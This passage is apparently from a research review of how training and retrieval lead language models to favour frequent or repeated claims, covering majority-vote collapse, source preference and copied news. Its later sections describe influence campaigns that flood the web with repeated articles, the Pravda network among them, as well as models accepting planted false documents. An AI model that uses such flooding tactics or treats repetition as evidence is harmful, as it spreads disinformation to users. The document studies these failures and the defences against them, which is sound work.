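Filters also affect which dialects stay in the training text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined 12 collections of training text and 16 filters, and found that most of the filters were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language. Some filters discard text that a small language model predicts poorly, which, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), removes minority dialects and less common languages. This comes close to confirmation bias in the choice of data, because it favors text that resembles what an earlier model already predicts. These findings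 concern whose writing gets left out, which affects the balance of claims only where the missing writers would have said something different.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and colleagues argued that web text overrepresents dominant views, and that models trained on it could keep reinforcing those views after society has moved on.

Governments can shape the text before any developer collects it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found 3.1 million matching documents, which is only 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending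 on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the origin of most was no longer obvious.

To test how scripted news affects a model, researchers gave the open model Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, scripted news most of all. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. At the end of the experiment, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy, while the original model and the one trained on web text answered that it is.

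Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models learn from, so the evidence about them is less direct. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human judges then compared the two answers in one language, without labels. They found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%.

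The pattern extends to 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders. The news summary *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet answered more favourably about a country in the local language than in English 75% of the time where media control was most severe, and 54% of the time where the press was freest. Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of these tests on newer models.

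The comparison across countries is only a correlation. People writing in a country's own language may describe it more favorably, with or without state control. The extra-pretraining experiment partly addresses this objection, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, including other state-controlled news about similar events. State media has probably influenced commercial models, but the size of that influence is unknown.

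### Advice that favours the status quo

Existing arrangements have had more time than new proposals to be written about, so one might expect models to favour them. A study of 11 models found that they do, at least on policy. The researchers sent nearly 55,000 prompts asking for advice on climate-related policies, cars, recipes and home heating. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), reports that the models endorsed 70% of plans already in place but only 34% of new ones. It describes the bias as clearest in policy and gives no figures for recipes or heating, so these percentages shouldn't be read as a general rate.

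The models did adjust their car recommendations to the user's country. They recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway, where electric car sales are very high, than to users in Canada. But in almost every country, they recommended electric cars less often than people there were already buying them.

Some preference for existing plans is reasonable, since they have usually passed some scrutiny and changing them costs money. Seth Wynes, a professor at Waterloo, thinks the same tendency could be very good in areas such as proven medical advice.

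The study doesn't identify the cause. Training text is always somewhat out of date, which could explain the car recommendations without any particular preference for the status quo. An existing policy may also be one the user has already chosen, so part of the gap could be sycophancy. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study of moral dilemmas, in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and their answers also depended on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no". A general bias towards one of those words wouldn't explain the Waterloo gap, because it should affect old and new plans alike. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would help to show whether the gap comes from the text or from later training.

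## How later training rewards the most common answer

A pretrained model roughly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and later training can make its most frequent answers even more frequent. Preference training does this if raters prefer familiar answers. Majority-vote training does it by design, because it rewards the model's most frequent answer.

### When judges prefer familiar answers

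Preference training usually begins with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how much people would like any given answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score as high as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it had before this training. Without the penalty, the model would maximize its score by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if just 51% of people preferred it to the alternative.

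The penalty is a constant, $\beta$, times the relative entropy between the new model and the old one. The best possible result has a known form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take as their starting point:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{old}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

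Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and the sum runs over all possible answers. When $\beta$ is small, the reward mostly determines which answers the model gives, and increasing $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

Training multiplies an answer's old probability by a factor that depends on the reward, much as Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. This would be a sensible way to update if judges rewarded answers only for the evidence behind them.

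But judges may also reward an answer for sounding familiar, and the old model has already counted familiarity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to psychological research in which people liked familiar text more and judged easily read statements to be more truthful. They write the reward as $t(y) + a \ln p_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $t(y)$ is the answer's real quality and $a$ is the weight that judges give to familiarity. Putting this into the formula gives

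$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}\; e^{t(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels and only the power changes the split between them. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 at a power of 2 (when $a$ equals $\beta$) and 88/12 at a power of 5. A power of 2 counts the old model's probabilities twice, the same mistake as counting a copied study twice.

Judges can still correct a common error if they reward accuracy enough, but this is harder when they also favor familiar answers. Suppose the old model gives the copied claim from the earlier example a probability of 97% and its better-supported denial 3%. For the denial to become as likely as the claim, its quality score must exceed the claim's by about $3.5\beta$ if judges ignore familiarity, and by about $7\beta$ if they favor it enough to produce a power of 2.

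Zhang and colleagues looked for a bias toward more probable answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under a model that had only been pretrained. People rated the more probable answers as more helpful. The estimate of $a$, the strength of this bias, was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

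This is better evidence about style than about beliefs. Since the answers in each pair were equally correct, the test can't show whether judges prefer a common falsehood to an unfamiliar truth. Some of the effect may not be bias, because clear writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful. The estimates also use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula wouldn't give the power for a real model.

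Later training does not always make answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. When variety does shrink, the largest drop comes during preference training in some model families and during the earlier training on example answers in others.

### When the old model outweighs the judges

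A minority view can become less likely even if judges don't favor familiar answers and the reward model represents their preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues show this for two answers with $\beta = 1$. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times the share of people who prefer it.

Suppose the old model gives one answer 90% of the time, but 70% of people prefer the other. Multiplying how often the old model gives each answer by the share of people who prefer it yields $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ and $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, so the trained model still gives the less popular answer 79% of the time. If people are evenly split and the old model favors one answer 99 to 1, the trained model does too. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model almost completely ignores a view that many people hold.

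Whether this is a mistake depends on the question, but the formula treats questions of taste and fact alike. On a matter of taste, a model that is supposed to reflect people's preferences should match the 70/30 split. On a factual question, the old model may draw on good evidence that the judges lack, and giving that evidence some weight would then be right.

In experiments with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the old model usually assigned one of two sampled answers a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of this, since each extra token makes a text less probable. The probabilities apply to exact wordings, so two answers with very different probabilities may still express the same opinion.

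Preference matching, a proposed remedy, replaces the penalty for leaving the old model with a bonus for varied answers. In theory, the trained model then gives each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, regardless of the old model's probabilities. In practice, the bonus would also encourage gibberish, so the method applies it only to answers that the old model finds reasonably probable. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. It also made Llama's text somewhat less predictable, and Llama's average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254.

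Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five answers, each with its probability, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. In another test, models asked to name a US state kept choosing states such as California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a distribution close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

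Asking a model the same question many times is a poor way to find the range of answers it could give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a model should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of its replies named the same one.

Neither remedy makes a model's answers depend on the strength of the evidence. Preference matching reproduces the judges' opinions, including any misconceptions they share. Asking for probabilities recovers something like the frequencies in the training text, so a claim that a hundred articles copied from one study would still get a much higher probability than its alternatives. Both remedies do, however, give readers a chance to see the minority answer.

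### Training on the majority vote

Majority-vote training rewards a model's most common answer, so it needs neither the judges used in preference training nor the answer checks used in training on verified outcomes. It relies on the fact that answers a model gives consistently are more often right, at least in subjects it knows well.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace the idea to work from 2004 and 2013 that trained classifiers to be more confident or to treat their own confident guesses as labels. This work assumed that examples of one category tend to cluster together, so a guess about an example well inside a cluster is probably correct. When such a guess is wrong, training on it produces the confirmation bias described earlier for image recognition.

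By 2023, researchers were fine-tuning language models on their own majority answers, typically for only one or a few rounds. In 2025, several groups turned this into a continuous loop. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe it in four steps:

1. Sample a number of answers to each problem from the current model, typically between 16 and 64.
2. Take the most frequent final answer to each problem as correct.
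3. Give a reward of 1 to every response that reaches this answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the rewarded responses more probable, then repeat with the updated model.

He and colleagues apply the preference-training formula to this reward. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best result of one round is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% probability could reach 80%, 92% and 97% after three rounds. Real training produces a smaller increase each round, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every round makes it more probable. Each round counts the model's existing opinion as new evidence, although Bayes' rule would require fresh evidence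 to justify this much confidence.

### Why more votes can make the answer worse

Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of majority votes, give an exact formula for the error when a question has two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that the majority in a sample differs from the more probable answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is

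$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

If the model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one, the error is $V$, the sampling noise, which shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. If the wrong answer is more likely, the error is $1 - V$, so adding samples increases it.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are correct. With three samples, all three are wrong 21.6% of the time and exactly two are wrong 43.2% of the time, so the majority vote is wrong about 65% of the time. With 101 samples, it is wrong about 98% of the time. This is the reverse of the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem.

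*Co-RL* (2026) proves that in a simplified model with two answers, repeated training moves the chance of a correct answer towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below. With more than two answers, a correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, adds to the pressure toward the most common answer. It rescales the rewards within each group of answers by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a share $f$ of the answers match the most common one, each of those scores $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ and each of the others scores $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$.

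When the winning answer has only 8 of 32 votes, each of those eight responses gets a score of +1.7, which strongly reinforces it even though the vote is weak evidence that it is right. When 31 of 32 agree, the one dissenting response gets a score of −5.6. *JURY-RL* (2026) proves that this penalty grows without limit as the group nears unanimity.

### When agreement rises and accuracy collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems. On two of them, training on the majority answer did about as well at its peak as training on the true answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on separate test problems rose at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer,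 almost regardless of the problem. Repeating one answer earns a perfect score for agreement even though it is hardly ever correct.

Stopping training early can prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers. Tuning the training settings doesn't seem to remove the need to stop early. He et al. varied four settings across five methods that reward a model for agreement or confidence, and performance eventually declined in nearly every run. Even with the most stable settings, models collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

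Average accuracy can hide declines on many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they had been getting wrong.

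The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse on 53.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Its average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%, since its most common answer was already right on most problems.

On the problems that Llama ended up failing, the correct answer was the most common one about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. Some of that drop is expected, because the comparison leaves out the problems Llama ended up getting right. But it still shows that many of these errors developed during training.

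Collapse can be harder to reverse than to prevent, which makes it a small-scale example of lock-in. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a small model that answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with one letter. After collapsing, it mostly gave the same letter for every question. In some set-ups, a bonus for varied answers that was large enough to prevent collapse was too small to reverse it, and the collapsed model needed a larger bonus to recover.

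### Where the method helps

Majority voting works best when the model already knows the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Only a model with extra mathematical pretraining improved under voting in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model from the same family, improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model that had failed in mathematics learned from voting after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning.

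A model can improve even when many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of problems. One training step combines the rewards from perhaps 256 problems into a single change to the parameters, and less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to a problem comes from the vote on that problem. If the wrong votes change the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the effects of the correct votes reinforce one another.

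Wilson and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the labels on a set of answers. They compared the resulting change in the model's parameters with the change produced by the true labels, using a score of 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the score at about 1. Flipping 20% by a common rule, which favoured short answers over long ones, cut it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule pushed the model away from the truth. Krestnikov found a similar contrast in pretraining.

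In their own training run, the wrong votes behaved like random errors. Of 66 hard test problems on which the majority was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance would explain. Training on true labels still did better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on the majority vote raised it to 77.2%.

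This seems to conflict with the damage that Lin and colleagues found, but Lin and colleagues' models returned to the same problems many times, which Wilson and colleagues say could let errors build up. In a study by He and colleagues, training on a small set of problems did not cause general collapse, even when the model's initial answers were wrong. A model could therefore become fixed on a few wrong answers and keep its general ability.

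Mistakes in algebra are mostly particular to one problem, but mistaken beliefs about the world can cause related errors. Someone who believes a popular account of a war or a diet will get many questions wrong in the same direction, and so will a model that has learned that account. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions. They trained only on math problems, so this remains a prediction, but it follows directly from the experiment with the common rule.

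### Abstaining when the vote is weak

One response is to reward the most common answer only when it wins clearly. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward the top answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, they reward no answer and penalise only those that are both rare and uncertain. An answer counts as uncertain if the model's word-by-word probabilities were unusually spread out as it wrote the answer.

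In the earlier example with eight votes, the wrong answer's lead was exactly 12.5 points, so the rule would have withheld the reward.

With 32 sampled answers per problem, abstaining raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on five benchmarks from 33.1% to 34.7%, although its score on one of them fell by two points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose much more, from 41.6% to 49.3%, but about 70% of that gain came from a single benchmark on which ordinary voting failed.

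As a warning sign, Lin and colleagues instead track how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one step to the next. While it is still changing, their system reduces the reward for agreement and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If one answer then takes over, the system skips some of the further training on that problem. For Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

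Wang and colleagues also make training more cautious when votes are close, and their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

These methods handle sampling noise and uncertain majorities well, but they do little against a confident mistake. In the two-answer case with 40% correct samples, the wrong answer typically gets 60% of the votes and leads by 20 points, so it passes Yan and colleagues' test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

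*Co-rewarding* (2025) asks the same question in different words, which makes training more stable. This should catch answers that depend on the wording, but a real misconception would lead to the same wrong answer after rephrasing.

### Checking votes with tools

When most of a model's answers share the same mistake, only information from outside the vote can correct it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to turn each solution into a short computer program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts as several votes instead of one.

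Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are correct, and that the check passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each answer that passes counts as five votes, and each one that fails counts as one. The correct answer wins with 168 votes, from 32 passes and 8 failures, against 108 for the wrong answer. If the check passed right and wrong answers equally often, the wrong answer would keep its 60% share. The check helps because correct answers are four times as likely as wrong ones to pass it in this example.

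For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method raised accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a small set of hard competition problems, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH-500. The gain should be larger on hard problems, because wrong majorities are more common there. The method's weakness is that the model that writes the programs may misread a problem in the same way as the model in training, in which case its program will confirm the wrong answer.

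*JURY-RL* uses a stricter check, in which the vote only proposes an answer and a formal proof has to confirm it. Liao and colleagues also extended their method to logic puzzles, using a program that tests whether a set of statements is consistent. These methods all need answers that a computer can check. No program can settle what caused a war or whether a policy worked, and for claims like these, text that has been copied many times is most likely to be mistaken for evidence.

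## How models choose between conflicting documents

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the documents it finds may contradict one another or what the model learned in training. A claim that is common on the web can then influence the answer twice, first through training and again through the search results, where it will often be common too.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

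Models often follow a plausible document even when they would have answered correctly without it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) chose questions on psychology, economics and health that each of five models, including GPT-5.4, got right at least 80% of the time. They then added a generated document arguing for a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more than half the time, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces tend to hide, than in their answers.

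A model can be right to follow a document that contradicts it, since the document may be correct. Failing to mention the conflict is harder to defend, because the user then has no reason to check.

How often models keep their learned answer against a contradicting document also depends on the kind of question. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested eight models and found that they did so 13.4% of the time on simple facts and 28.4% of the time on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that when the prompt contains documents on both sides, models tend to pick the side that matches what they learned.

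### Repetition against credibility

Early research on what persuades models examined the documents rather than who published them. A 2024 study by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, for example, looked at relevance and style. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of the source on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers invented all the facts and sources so that the models could not rely on what they had already learned. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building or other entity, identical except for one detail such as a nationality. A label on each table named its source, which was a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The model had to choose between answers A and B. The models received each of the 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders, because many models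 favour a particular position.

The measure of source preference is the change in an answer's probability when the sources are named:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a newspaper supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the newspaper is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference for A that is unrelated to the source.

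All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Their combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are a reasonable rule of thumb, although Schuster and colleagues don't present the ranking as correct and note that lobbyists can capture institutions.

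The next experiment presented conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users. It separately varied how many users supported their claim and how many times the table containing it appeared. The table below gives the average shift in source preference, in points, from a baseline of one user and one appearance of the table.

| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
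| One social media user | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two social media users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

All the models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government's claim when two users shared a single table.

These models responded much more to the number of tables than to the number of users, so they were not mainly counting sources. A second copy of a table added about 28 to 30 points, while a second user added only about 4 to 6. Earlier studies had found that models follow the majority, but in those studies an extra source also brought extra text, so much of the effect may have been due to repetition.

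The small shift in the single-table version might be justified, because two names on one table could indicate a joint statement, which deserves less weight than two separate ones. That reasoning can't justify a 30-point shift when one user's table appears twice.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

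The main limit of this design is that models had to choose between two claims and couldn't reason step by step or write a free answer. When both claims are equally plausible, the best response may be that nobody can tell. Schuster and colleagues repeated the source-ranking test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. Most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources the same way as before. But this check didn't cover the effect of repetition.

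### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also propose a remedy. They train a copy of the model, the student, to treat a prompt with a repeated table as the original model, the teacher, treats the same prompt without the repetition. The training loss is

$$L = 0.2\,D(t \parallel s_1) + 0.8\,D(t \parallel s_2)$$

Here $t$ and $s_1$ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities without repetition, $s_2$ is the student's with repetition, and $D$ is the relative entropy. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

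The researchers tested this method on one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on claims from newspapers and private people, then tested it on claims from government agencies and social media users. They also prompted the trained model to consider credibility. When a government claim competed with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. When a government claim competed with one from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

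The method uses the teacher's source preferences as its standard, so it preserves any bad ones. Schuster and colleagues also don't know whether it works outside their simple tables. In their experiment, deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem just as well. This is harder with real search results, because copies are rarely exact and it can matter who published them.

### Reprints and rewritten news

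Copies are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

They then gave four models false claims about invented people, backed by invented news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

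| Model | One report | Three copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models, which ignored the note. For the two Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, but Flash already accepted almost anything in a single report, which left little room for an increase.

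Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it didn't do so by counting sources. It accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, which any language model can now produce in seconds. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, fewer than when it had just one report, and it also rejected true claims. It seems to have taken the note as a warning.

Repetition did not always make models more likely to accept a claim. The two small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and Llama accepted none when all three copies came from one outlet. These results differ from Schuster and colleagues' findings with repeated tables, so the size of the effect in small models depends on the set-up.

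Metales and colleagues suggest grouping the copies and showing the model one report from each group. In a simulated stream of news, models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. However, software that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles a language model had reworded.

A second detector checked each article for names, dates and figures that the earlier report lacked. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists usually add details. So much of the dependence between sources in ordinary news would still go unnoticed.

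### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document carried a matching web address or an "unknown" label, and the prompt told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable fan fiction, so the model should have declined to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 each repeated the fan fiction 99.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best, repeating it 71% of the time.

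Reasoning helped much more when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When a *New York Times*-style article conflicted with fan fiction, GPT-4o failed to give the article's answer 28% of the time, compared with 8% for o3.

This advantage didn't carry over to writing summaries. In 11 of 12 pairings of a reliable and an unreliable source, o3 included material from the unreliable source more often than GPT-4o did. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did better than both but still failed regularly. In one case, its reasoning included the point that fan fiction is creative writing, but its summary still named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

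Models have even more trouble telling real news outlets apart. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named outlet had given a particular figure. A model should move its answer further toward the figure when the outlet is reliable than when it is unreliable. In comparisons between pairs of outlets, the models moved further for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time, barely better than chance. An outlet's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, but both effects were tiny.

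Newer and larger models were no better at this, though they were better at judging the figures themselves. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Asking models to rate the outlet before answering helped a little. Their ratings agreed moderately well with those of experts, but the models used even their own ratings inconsistently.

The clear ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it came from comparing government agencies with anonymous accounts, on facts the models couldn't know. Models seem to distinguish broad kinds of source much better than individual outlets.

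Models can also use a source's track record when the prompt contains one. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) told six models about two villagers who forecast river levels. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave the better forecaster's new predictions more credence, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. Most also trusted that villager more about the natural causes of local events, but hardly more about spiritual causes.

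Reasoning only partly protects models from being misled. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) cites a simulation in which reasoning models gave in to a majority about 3% of the time, while other models did so up to 19% of the time. It also cites a study in which reasoning models were still vulnerable to false premises. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), step-by-step reasoning sometimes made models easier to mislead, but asking them to reflect on their answer in a follow-up turn helped in nearly every setting. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

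### How much evidence stands behind an answer

To weigh a new document properly, a model also needs to track how much evidence its current answer is based on. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 32 in 64 will both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate far more.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and asked for an estimate. Let $a$ be how strongly the final estimate depends on the old share of heads, and $S$ how strongly it depends on the share in $m$ new tosses. The old evidence is then worth

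$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

new tosses. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is four times $S$, so $w$ is 64.

The models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the results were presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 for both formats, but the models also followed the written counts when those were wrong.

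Coin tosses are much simpler than documents, but chatbots often work from summaries of earlier searches and conversations. A summary that keeps the conclusion could easily make a chatbot too slow or too quick to revise it when new evidence arrives.

Older models also reacted to irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that such passages lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%.

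### Flooding the web with repeated claims

If repetition sways models, someone could influence their answers by publishing a claim thousands of times. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly.

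Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

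Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else, a situation known as a data void. They argue that if flooding had worked, the chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to all kinds of questions.

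That argument is weaker than it looks, because a flood of articles would also have the most effect where nobody else has written anything. An analysis in Lawfare combines the two explanations, arguing that repeated stories fill the voids. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of copies while keeping the other coverage the same. Schuster and colleagues did this on a tiny scale and found that one extra copy was enough to outweigh a better source. It is still unknown whether this happens in real searches, which may return many good sources.

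Later audits fit the idea that coverage matters a great deal. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined topics with little mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on an analysis by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported the claims, and 52% rebutted them.

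The risk seems lower on more ordinary questions. In a larger study described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), leading chatbots repeated Kremlin claims much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when the question was about Ukraine in general. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier, higher figures mainly to small sets of questions.

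Companies try to influence chatbots in the same way. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of promotional articles, some for firms that sell this influence as a service. In 21 of 25 answers about which such firms were good, AI assistants named at least one that the network promoted. This overlap doesn't prove that the articles caused the recommendations. The network also published articles defending its clients' reputations, but 19 of 25 answers about one client, a stock-advice firm, still mentioned its regulatory penalty.

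## Whether models test their own hypotheses

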